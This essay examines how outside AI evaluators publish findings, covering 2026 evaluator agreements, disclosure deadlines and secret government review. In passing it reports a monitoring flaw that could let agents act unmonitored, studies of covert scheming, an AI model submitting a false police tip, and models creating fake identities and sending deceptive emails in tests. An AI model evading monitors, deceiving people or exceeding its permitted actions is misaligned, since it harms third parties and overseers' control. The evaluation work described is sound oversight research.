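A quarterly report can still come too late. If evaluators make discoveries evenly through a 90-day quarter and publish only at the end, the company's review begins an average of 45 days after a finding. This delay matters little for a weakness in staff training, but a lot for a fault in a model due for release next week. Evaluators could publish more often than the quarterly minimum. Charnock and colleagues also want them to take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. A board can stop a launch, but customers would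 still not know about the fault.

Evaluators can also be slow. METR's *Updates* show that it published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least 50 and 66 days after the report. Editorial control lets an evaluator publish a review as soon as it is ready, but doesn't provide the staff to finish it sooner.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

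In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems while hosting them. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Under his proposal, the company could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a broader category than the Forum's "critical interests" in intellectual property, since a damaging test result could affect sales. How much evaluators can publish therefore depends partly on how Anthropic applies the rule about unfavourable findings.

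OpenAI followed within days. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and the company said they should have "editorial independence". Later that month both companies signed the White House pledge on outside evaluation. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it did not specify how the reviews would work.

In private, the companies were asking for more control than these statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that outsiders working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One source said the two sides were discussing having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would address leaks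 by individuals without giving the company control over a report.

One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. When Reuters asked about the talks, Anthropic confirmed part of the Reuters account but said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and established a working relationship.

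OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The significance of this concession depends on what OpenAI counts as confidential. If the term covers an evaluator's own test results, OpenAI can remove most of what makes a report informative without rejecting the report.

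An assessment from the summer had much tighter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more openness in future work. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Readers of the summary could not check the fixes or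 tell how much was missing.

### The terms the companies announced

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. Those on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. The highest tier, which only METR has reached, adds access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops and office space. Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR promised that its report would describe the scope and limits of its work, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

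OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months to examine whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that each organisation gets some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs.

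The table takes Anthropic's terms from reports by Reuters and UA.News, and OpenAI's and Apollo's statements from quotations by thezvi. "Not reported" means none of these accounts covers the point.

| Agreement | Who approves publication | What the company may redact | Can the evaluator contest a redaction publicly? | What else the evaluator cannot publish | Deadline for the company's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
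| Anthropic, lowest tier (includes SecureBio) | Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | Anything Anthropic does not approve | Not reported |
| Anthropic, middle tier | No company approval needed | Categories not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | No company approval needed | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Not reported | Not reported |
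| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No company approval reported | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | What employees say, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Not reported |
| OpenAI and METR | No company approval reported | Confidential information | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
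| OpenAI and Transluce | No company approval reported | Confidential information | Not reported | Results about models used only inside OpenAI | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | No company approval reported | Confidential information | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to what the Forum's signatories want, partly because METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. According to Reuters, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, so Anthropic should seldom need to redact them. METR has already published an assessment of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research in October 2026. It was on METR's home page by early December, no more than five weeks after the month ended.

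SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. This seems to conflict with SecureBio's own principles, under which it controls the writing of its reports and developers cannot hide unfavourable results. But those principles cover assessments of models, so they may not apply to a review of a company's risk report. SecureBio may also have control over the content of its review but need Anthropic's permission to release it.

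Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. A trial period is a reasonable way to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets. But it also makes editorial freedom a reward from the company, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid embarrassing the company in its first report. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing the requirements for more access and broader rights in advance, and basing them on security and accuracy.

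The agreement with Apollo protects Apollo's conclusions better than the evidence for them. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's training rewarded a model for evading its safeguards. OpenAI couldn't remove the conclusion for being embarrassing, but it could remove the training records behind it as confidential. Apollo could then tell readers how the redaction affected their ability to judge the conclusion. Readers would have to trust Apollo, but that is better than never learning of the problem.

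Apollo's rule on conversations is similar. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But while OpenAI is still considering the request, Apollo may have nothing to report, and no deadline for an answer has been announced.

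Transluce's restriction matters most for models that OpenAI never releases. If one of them failed a safety test, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public, even though OpenAI might be using the model in its own research. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

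### Does OpenAI's programme meet its pledge?

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

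The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak called the promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni said that in the week he left, he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. He said that when he asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, nobody had a good answer.

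OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

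All three former employees have a personal dispute with the company, but readers can judge this point without trusting them. An OpenAI employee can discuss work with most colleagues without the company's permission, so the announced terms are narrower than "employee-like access", even if they improve on what evaluators had before. Thezvi takes much the same view, welcoming the pilots as a voluntary step but noting that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

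OpenAI came closer to keeping its promise of editorial independence. It told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports, and Apollo's terms rule out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But limits on access can keep a finding out of a report as effectively as a veto. For example, an evaluator who can't read internal messages won't find the one in which an engineer warns about a faulty monitor.

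### What editorial control leaves unsolved

Editorial control doesn't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the paper with Kalkar, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged that while drafting their report on the Hugging Face break-in, they weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

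The same pressure can affect timing. An evaluator who finishes a critical report two days before a launch may decide to check it for another week, and outsiders could not tell whether the delay was meant to catch errors or to avoid upsetting the company. If the schedule were fixed before the work began, neither the company's complaints nor the evaluator's nerves would move the publication date.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 does too little about these incentives. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* gives the example of a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and founds an evaluation group with money from their father, an investor in the company. While the man is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting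 and pending offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed, which would address the job offer but not the leverage.

Independent funding helps only partly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing one company's cooperation need not threaten its survival, but it would still lose the access that company provides. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also questions the independence of the Forum's members, linking many of them to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. These ties don't show that anyone altered a report, but they are a reason to publish enough evidence for readers to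 check the evaluator as well as the company, and redactions make such checks harder.

Kalkar and colleagues object to relying on the goodwill of a few companies at all. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, so they won't be able to avoid scrutiny there by turning evaluators away. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations qualify as official verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois's annual audits could still miss any model released and replaced between two visits.

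## The case for private notice first and publication by a fixed date

A publication date can be fixed before the company or the evaluator sees the findings. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually set the date when they first report the flaw to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software). This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor time to repair the flaw but normally no power to postpone publication.

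### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw and the date when the details will become public. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, normally asks vendors not to share its reports unnecessarily. The team says that sharing secret reports more widely has led to leaks and slower repairs (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated).

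The vendor should then confirm that it has the report. The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies suggest doing so within two to three business days in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA itself recently had trouble receiving a report. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), a researcher found some of the agency's access keys in a public code repository, but nine emails about them went unanswered. The agency learned of the problem on 15 May 2026, when a journalist asked about it.

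Next, the vendor judges how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and ideally lets the researcher test it. Project Zero's researchers have several times found that a first fix was incomplete or created a new flaw. If a vendor doesn't answer, the researcher can contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that reaches vendors and publishes flaws on researchers' behalf.

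The researcher publishes the details on the deadline, even if there is no fix. The researcher publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, because users need to protect themselves and secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from every attacker.

### Current deadlines

The table compares CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic needs a policy because its models find flaws in other organisations' software.

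| Organisation | Normal deadline | If attacks have begun | Main grounds for more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably earlier, with no set number of days | The repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system |
| CISA | Agreed with the vendor, but CISA may publish from day 45 if the vendor is unresponsive or won't set a reasonable timetable | May change the timetable | Users need time to install the fix, or a standard has to change |
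| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days | Disclosure would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay could help prevent |
| Anthropic | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others | 7 days | The software is hard to update, or a technical specification has to change |

CERT/CC's rule has barely changed since CERT/CC (2000) announced it on a security mailing list, while Project Zero has changed its rule several times. From 2021 until 13 November 2026, the team followed a "90 + 30" policy, under which a vendor had 90 days to release a fix and users then had 30 days to install it before the details came out. Under the new policy, the details come out on day 90 whatever the vendor has done.

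The new rule lengthens some embargoes and shortens others. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, Project Zero now publishes on day 90 instead of day 77. If the fix comes on day 90, Project Zero publishes that day instead of on day 120. Vendors that work quickly therefore give their users more time to install the fix than before, at least until the deadline drops to 60 days.

Project Zero has granted only five exceptions to its disclosure deadline in twelve years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most computers, which stayed under embargo for 216 days.

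In July 2025 the team also began announcing that a report exists, at first as a trial and now as part of its regular policy. Within about a week of contacting a vendor, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that many flaws are in parts that other companies build into their products, such as the chips in phones. A phone maker that knows about a report can ask the chip maker for the fix.

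The announcement also lets outsiders see whether Project Zero keeps to its deadlines. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing some high-severity and critical flaws, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. A vendor that expects such extensions has less reason to fix flaws quickly.

### Why a deadline speeds up repairs

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public authority that decides how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor that decides when to release the fix. Working quickly takes the vendor's staff away from other work, while delay leaves customers exposed. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to take longer than would be best for everyone. The authority can push the vendor to work faster by shortening the secret period, because further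 delay costs the vendor more once the flaw is public. In the model, a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better fix.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fix completed in *x* days costs the vendor 3,600/*x* units. While the flaw is secret, attackers who have found it themselves do 1 unit of harm a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of that. Once the details are public, the harm rises to 5 units a day until the fix is out.

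Without a deadline, the vendor chooses the *x* that minimises its own costs:

3,600/*x* + *x*/4

Without a deadline, the vendor would take 120 days. Counting all the harm, the best time is 60 days, which minimises the total, 3,600/*x* + *x*. With a 60-day deadline, working one day longer would save the vendor slightly less than 1 unit but expose it to 1.25 units of harm from the published flaw, so it finishes on day 60. The deadline therefore lowers the total from 150 units to 120.

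A deadline can be too short. If the details come out on day 30, the vendor still saves money by working slowly and releases the fix on about day 54. Attackers can use the published, unrepaired flaw for about 24 days, and the total cost rises to about 215 units, more than with no deadline. If the vendor thinks the researcher will never enforce the deadline, it goes back to planning for day 120.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested whether vendors fix flaws sooner after disclosure. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated that a vendor that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment if the flaw had been disclosed. Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have other causes. The study also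 measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is meant to work mainly through the threat of publication.

Project Zero's own record gives some evidence that the threat of publication speeds up repairs. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took over six months. Between February 2015 and July 2025, when the deadline was 90 days with a possible 14-day extension, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The remaining 60 were unrepaired at publication.

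Vendors fixed 80% of the flaws still open on day 90 within the next two weeks, which suggests that many were working to the deadline. But Google Project Zero offered the two-week extension only to vendors that promised a fix in time, so these were the cases closest to completion. Vendors may also have become faster over those years for other reasons, and Project Zero acknowledges that some put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

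### Whether disclosure leads to more attacks

Disclosure can greatly increase attacks on a flaw. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Secrecy had kept most attackers from using the flaws, although it had not protected the early victims.

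Project Zero argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws makes little difference in the short term. An attacker usually needs several flaws to take over a device, and the team typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to turn that report into a working attack could probably have used another flaw instead. This argument is plausible for Project Zero's reports, but the team is defending its own policy, and the argument doesn't apply to a flaw that attackers can use on its own.

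Google's threat researchers counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Most of the growth seems to have come from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI tools help attackers learn from fixes and published code. Attackers exploited one flaw, which an AI system had discovered, within four days of its disclosure. But vendors and researchers disclosed more than 10,000 flaws in August, so attackers exploit well under 1% of disclosed flaws.

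Keeping the details of a flaw secret after a fix is out also protects users less than it seems to. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that AI now lets them do this almost at once. This is why Project Zero dropped the 30 days it allowed for installing fixes before it published the details, even though users still need that time.

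### How AI has changed the right deadline

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. CISA and its partners warn in their 2026 guide that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw independently. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Project Glasswing gave organisations early access to Anthropic's models to secure important software. Those organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. If defenders can find flaws that quickly, attackers with similar models can find many of the same ones. Anthropic reports that different people are increasingly finding the same flaw, though its announcement doesn't give a rate.

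The simplified model shows why this favours shorter deadlines. If attackers find secret flaws more often, so that a secret flaw does 4 units of harm a day and a published one still does 5, each day the vendor runs past the deadline adds only 1 unit of harm instead of 4. AI can also make repairs cheaper. If it cuts the vendor's repair costs to a quarter and the harm stays at its original level, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30, and the vendor meets it.

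The claim that repairs now take less work is the weaker part of this argument. AI may write a fix in minutes, but people still have to check that it doesn't break anything, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in IT Pro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could lead some of them to stop trying to meet the deadline. They also worried that staff would repair flaws with a deadline before more serious ones without one. Project Zero is phasing in its new deadlines partly for these reasons. Anthropic will agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, and its deadlines don't apply to flaws found by AI that no person has reviewed.

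The two policies also differ on whether a serious flaw should have a shorter deadline. Anthropic's new policy gives vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, but Project Zero uses a single deadline because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but the harm also depends on what attackers can do with the flaw, and a vendor with too few engineers has to fix some flaws before others, so Anthropic's approach makes more sense for a long list of flaws of varying severity. The difference matters less for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with a substantial effect on security.

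Shorter embargoes will help only if users can keep up with installing the fixes after publication. In June 2026 CISA told federal agencies to install some fixes in as little as three days, but its first analysis of one agency's systems put only 1% of flaws in that group, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). Most fixes could wait for the next system upgrade. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" and to start with systems exposed to the internet.

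### Applying the method to AI models

AI developers had no comparable rules when researchers began to call for them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that, of seven leading developers whose policies were reviewed, none fully protected outsiders who tested models in good faith. Under the developers' terms of service, these researchers could face bans or legal action. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes through which developers would accept many kinds of reports and promise not to sue, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns.

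Private reports and deadlines carry over easily from software security to AI, but flaws in AI models are often harder to repair. A programmer can usually remove a software flaw by correcting the faulty code. When someone finds a way around an AI model's safeguards, the developer can block that method and retrain the model, but a slightly different wording may still work. If publication had to wait for a complete repair, it might never happen. A fixed date avoids this, as long as the report leaves out the method. Evaluators can still say which safeguard failed, what kind of help the model gave, what the developer changed and how well the change worked when retested.

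How a developer distributes its model also affects the deadline. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update it for everyone at once without users installing anything, which supports a shorter embargo than for most software. If people have downloaded the model, as they can with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the developer can release a better version but can't change existing copies. An embargo may give those users time to add their own safeguards, but after that, more delay does little to protect anyone.

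One flaw may also affect many developers, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes works on others. Telling all of them allows more repairs, but CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. CERT/CC accepts that risk and often informs even vendors whose products don't have the flaw, provided it trusts them. Project Zero normally informs only the vendor responsible for the repair. For a flaw shared by several AI models, CERT/CC's approach seems better, because each developer has to repair its own model. Setting one deadline for everyone prevents the slowest developer from delaying publication.

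A developer that finds a flaw in a competitor's model could misuse the information. Project Zero has the same problem because it is part of Google, and it typically lets only its own members and a few engineers working with them see unpublished reports. An AI developer could similarly keep a report from the staff who build or sell its own models.

Much of what evaluators find isn't a flaw that attackers could use. A model's score on a test of biological knowledge may be worrying, but publishing the score doesn't make the model more dangerous, and there may be nothing to repair. In such cases, the developer needs time only to check the facts and remove sensitive details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, so 30 days would be hard to justify.

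Even the new 30-day deadlines are too long for many decisions about AI models. For GPT-5, a 30-day deadline that began when OpenAI received METR's preliminary results would have ended 24 days after the model's release. Evaluators could set a shorter deadline for findings relevant to a launch, or the developer could agree not to launch until the deadline has passed. Otherwise, evaluators can at least follow Project Zero and announce early that they have reported a problem, without describing it. Customers would then know to ask about it before relying on the model.

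### Telling the people affected

Coordinated disclosure gives early notice mainly to people who can fix a flaw. When an AI system causes harm in the real world, its developer can change the system, but other people may have to deal with the consequences.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched a description near the scene. The model had been making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Anthropic's October report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

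Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic said the incidents in its report had minimal impact, but the police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

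Anthropic took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice to discover what had happened. Under a rule requiring notice within a day of discovery, the police would have heard only about eight days sooner. To warn people sooner than that, Anthropic would have had to check more quickly what its models were doing on other organisations' websites. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem also gives it no reason to look harder. Legal deadlines for incident reports can have the same weakness.

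If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent the nine days after the discovery looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned someone who matched the description. The police only needed to know which tip to ignore, so Anthropic could have told them privately on the first day, before it understood the cause and well before its public report.

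## The case for reporting to governments instead of the public

A private warning to the Philadelphia police would have been enough, because only they needed to ignore the tip. Some findings about dangerous AI models are similar. If a government can act on a danger and the public can't, evaluators could tell only officials, at least until the danger has passed.

### What officials can do with a private report

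Officials may have more power than the public to change a release. In the worked example, publishing the report on 20 June was worth 35 units, but only 10 of those came from the release decision, because publication had a 10% chance of improving a decision with a stake of 100. Suppose the full report contains secret details that no public version could include, and that officials who read them have a 40% chance of improving the decision. A private report is then worth 40 units, more than the public version, even if nobody else reads it. If the details give officials no more influence than the public has, the private report is worth only 10. The best choice is to send officials the full report and publish it without the secret details on the same day, which would be worth 40 + 5 + 12 + 8 = 65 units if officials have the 40% chance.

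Governments also have information that private evaluators lack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that good tests start from specific ways of causing harm, and that working these out often requires very sensitive information about the people who might try them. For instance, if intelligence officers knew that a group was stuck on one step in making a toxin, testers could check whether a model solves that step. If it did and the result were published, the group would learn which model to ask. Officials can instead ask the developer to fix the weakness without revealing it to attackers.

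Secret tests are also harder to cheat on. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, so the institute wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests.

These advantages matter little unless officials have enough time. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary review framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before passing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to help secure critical infrastructure. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

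The British institute estimates that quick automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, and that fuller tests with human experts take another one to two weeks. Doing both in turn would leave 2 to 16 of the 30 days for repairs, and a 14-day limit would have left none. The most thorough tests take several weeks, so even 30 days may be too short.

Officials also need some power over the developer, because a confidential report is much more useful to an authority that can withdraw a model than to one that can only negotiate. The order's section on new models does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance permission, so under the framework officials can ask for changes but not insist on them. The European Commission has more power. From August 2026, its enforcement measures were to include demands for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's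 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Why outsiders can't tell whether officials acted

When a developer releases a model after a secret review, outsiders can't tell whether officials found no danger, had one fixed or missed one. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that such a review fails at its main job of giving the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If something goes wrong, a business using the model can't tell whether it made a mistake itself or the reviewers overlooked a flaw. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved the model.

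The same doubt arises when officials restrict a model. Londoño notes that the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A judge has ruled that Trump acted unlawfully in blacklisting Anthropic, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The models may have been too dangerous to export, but a government with that record can't expect outsiders to assume its secret decisions are about safety.

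Legislators with access to secrets could check on the public's behalf, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does with the intelligence agencies. Such a committee's conclusions can take a long time to reach voters, as those in the Russia report did. In the American case, Congress didn't know the framework's details either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

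Londoño accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

### What government testers publish

The British institute has published its testing software and its results for four large language models. Its pre-deployment tests mainly serve developers, and it aims to report to them before release. To save time, it drafts the report, including the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline statements it expects to make, before it receives the model. This could also speed up publication, because reviewers could approve most of the text before there were results to dispute.

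The institute limits access to sensitive work to people on named lists, and it uses code names to hide the company and the exercise from anyone outside the testing team. These precautions protect developers' secrets, but outsiders may never learn that a test took place. Londoño's objection to the American reviews therefore applies in Britain too. The institute at least avoids false reassurance, because it considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

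Officials may withhold a finding even from the model's developer. The institute was still working out how to tell companies about results that bear on national security, and under the American order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If officials decide not to share a finding, the company able to fix the model won't know what is wrong with it.

Government testers can publish embarrassing results quickly when they choose to. In July 2026, during the British institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan,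 2026) reports that the institute had disclosed all this by 6 August, although its researchers didn't yet fully understand the cause. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its rules, so the institute might have struggled to keep the matter private.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. According to TecnoAndroid, the administration expanded its work with companies so that CAISI could examine unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Londoño says the government doesn't publish the results of reviews under the White House framework.

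Outside evaluators who report privately also depend on officials taking them seriously. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration had long distrusted many of them because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some evaluators had nevertheless met with CAISI by late September.

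### The White House framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, and on 4 August they described it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They also said they would not publish it, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models, which people can't download, if they are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch, and the companies' own employees would have limited access during the review. Testing so late leaves less time to change the model.

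The government has a clear reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because the executive order classifies the benchmarking process. It has given less reason for withholding the rest. A White House spokesperson quoted by TechRadar said only that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified.

This secrecy may undermine the framework. Participation is voluntary, and Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not submit their models because they knew too little about the process. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to release the document, arguing that secrecy could entrench the largest developers.

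Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

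In its letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft order and 46 pages of messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. To justify withholding the framework, the government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice. The national security exemption applies to classified information, but TecnoAndroid reported that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

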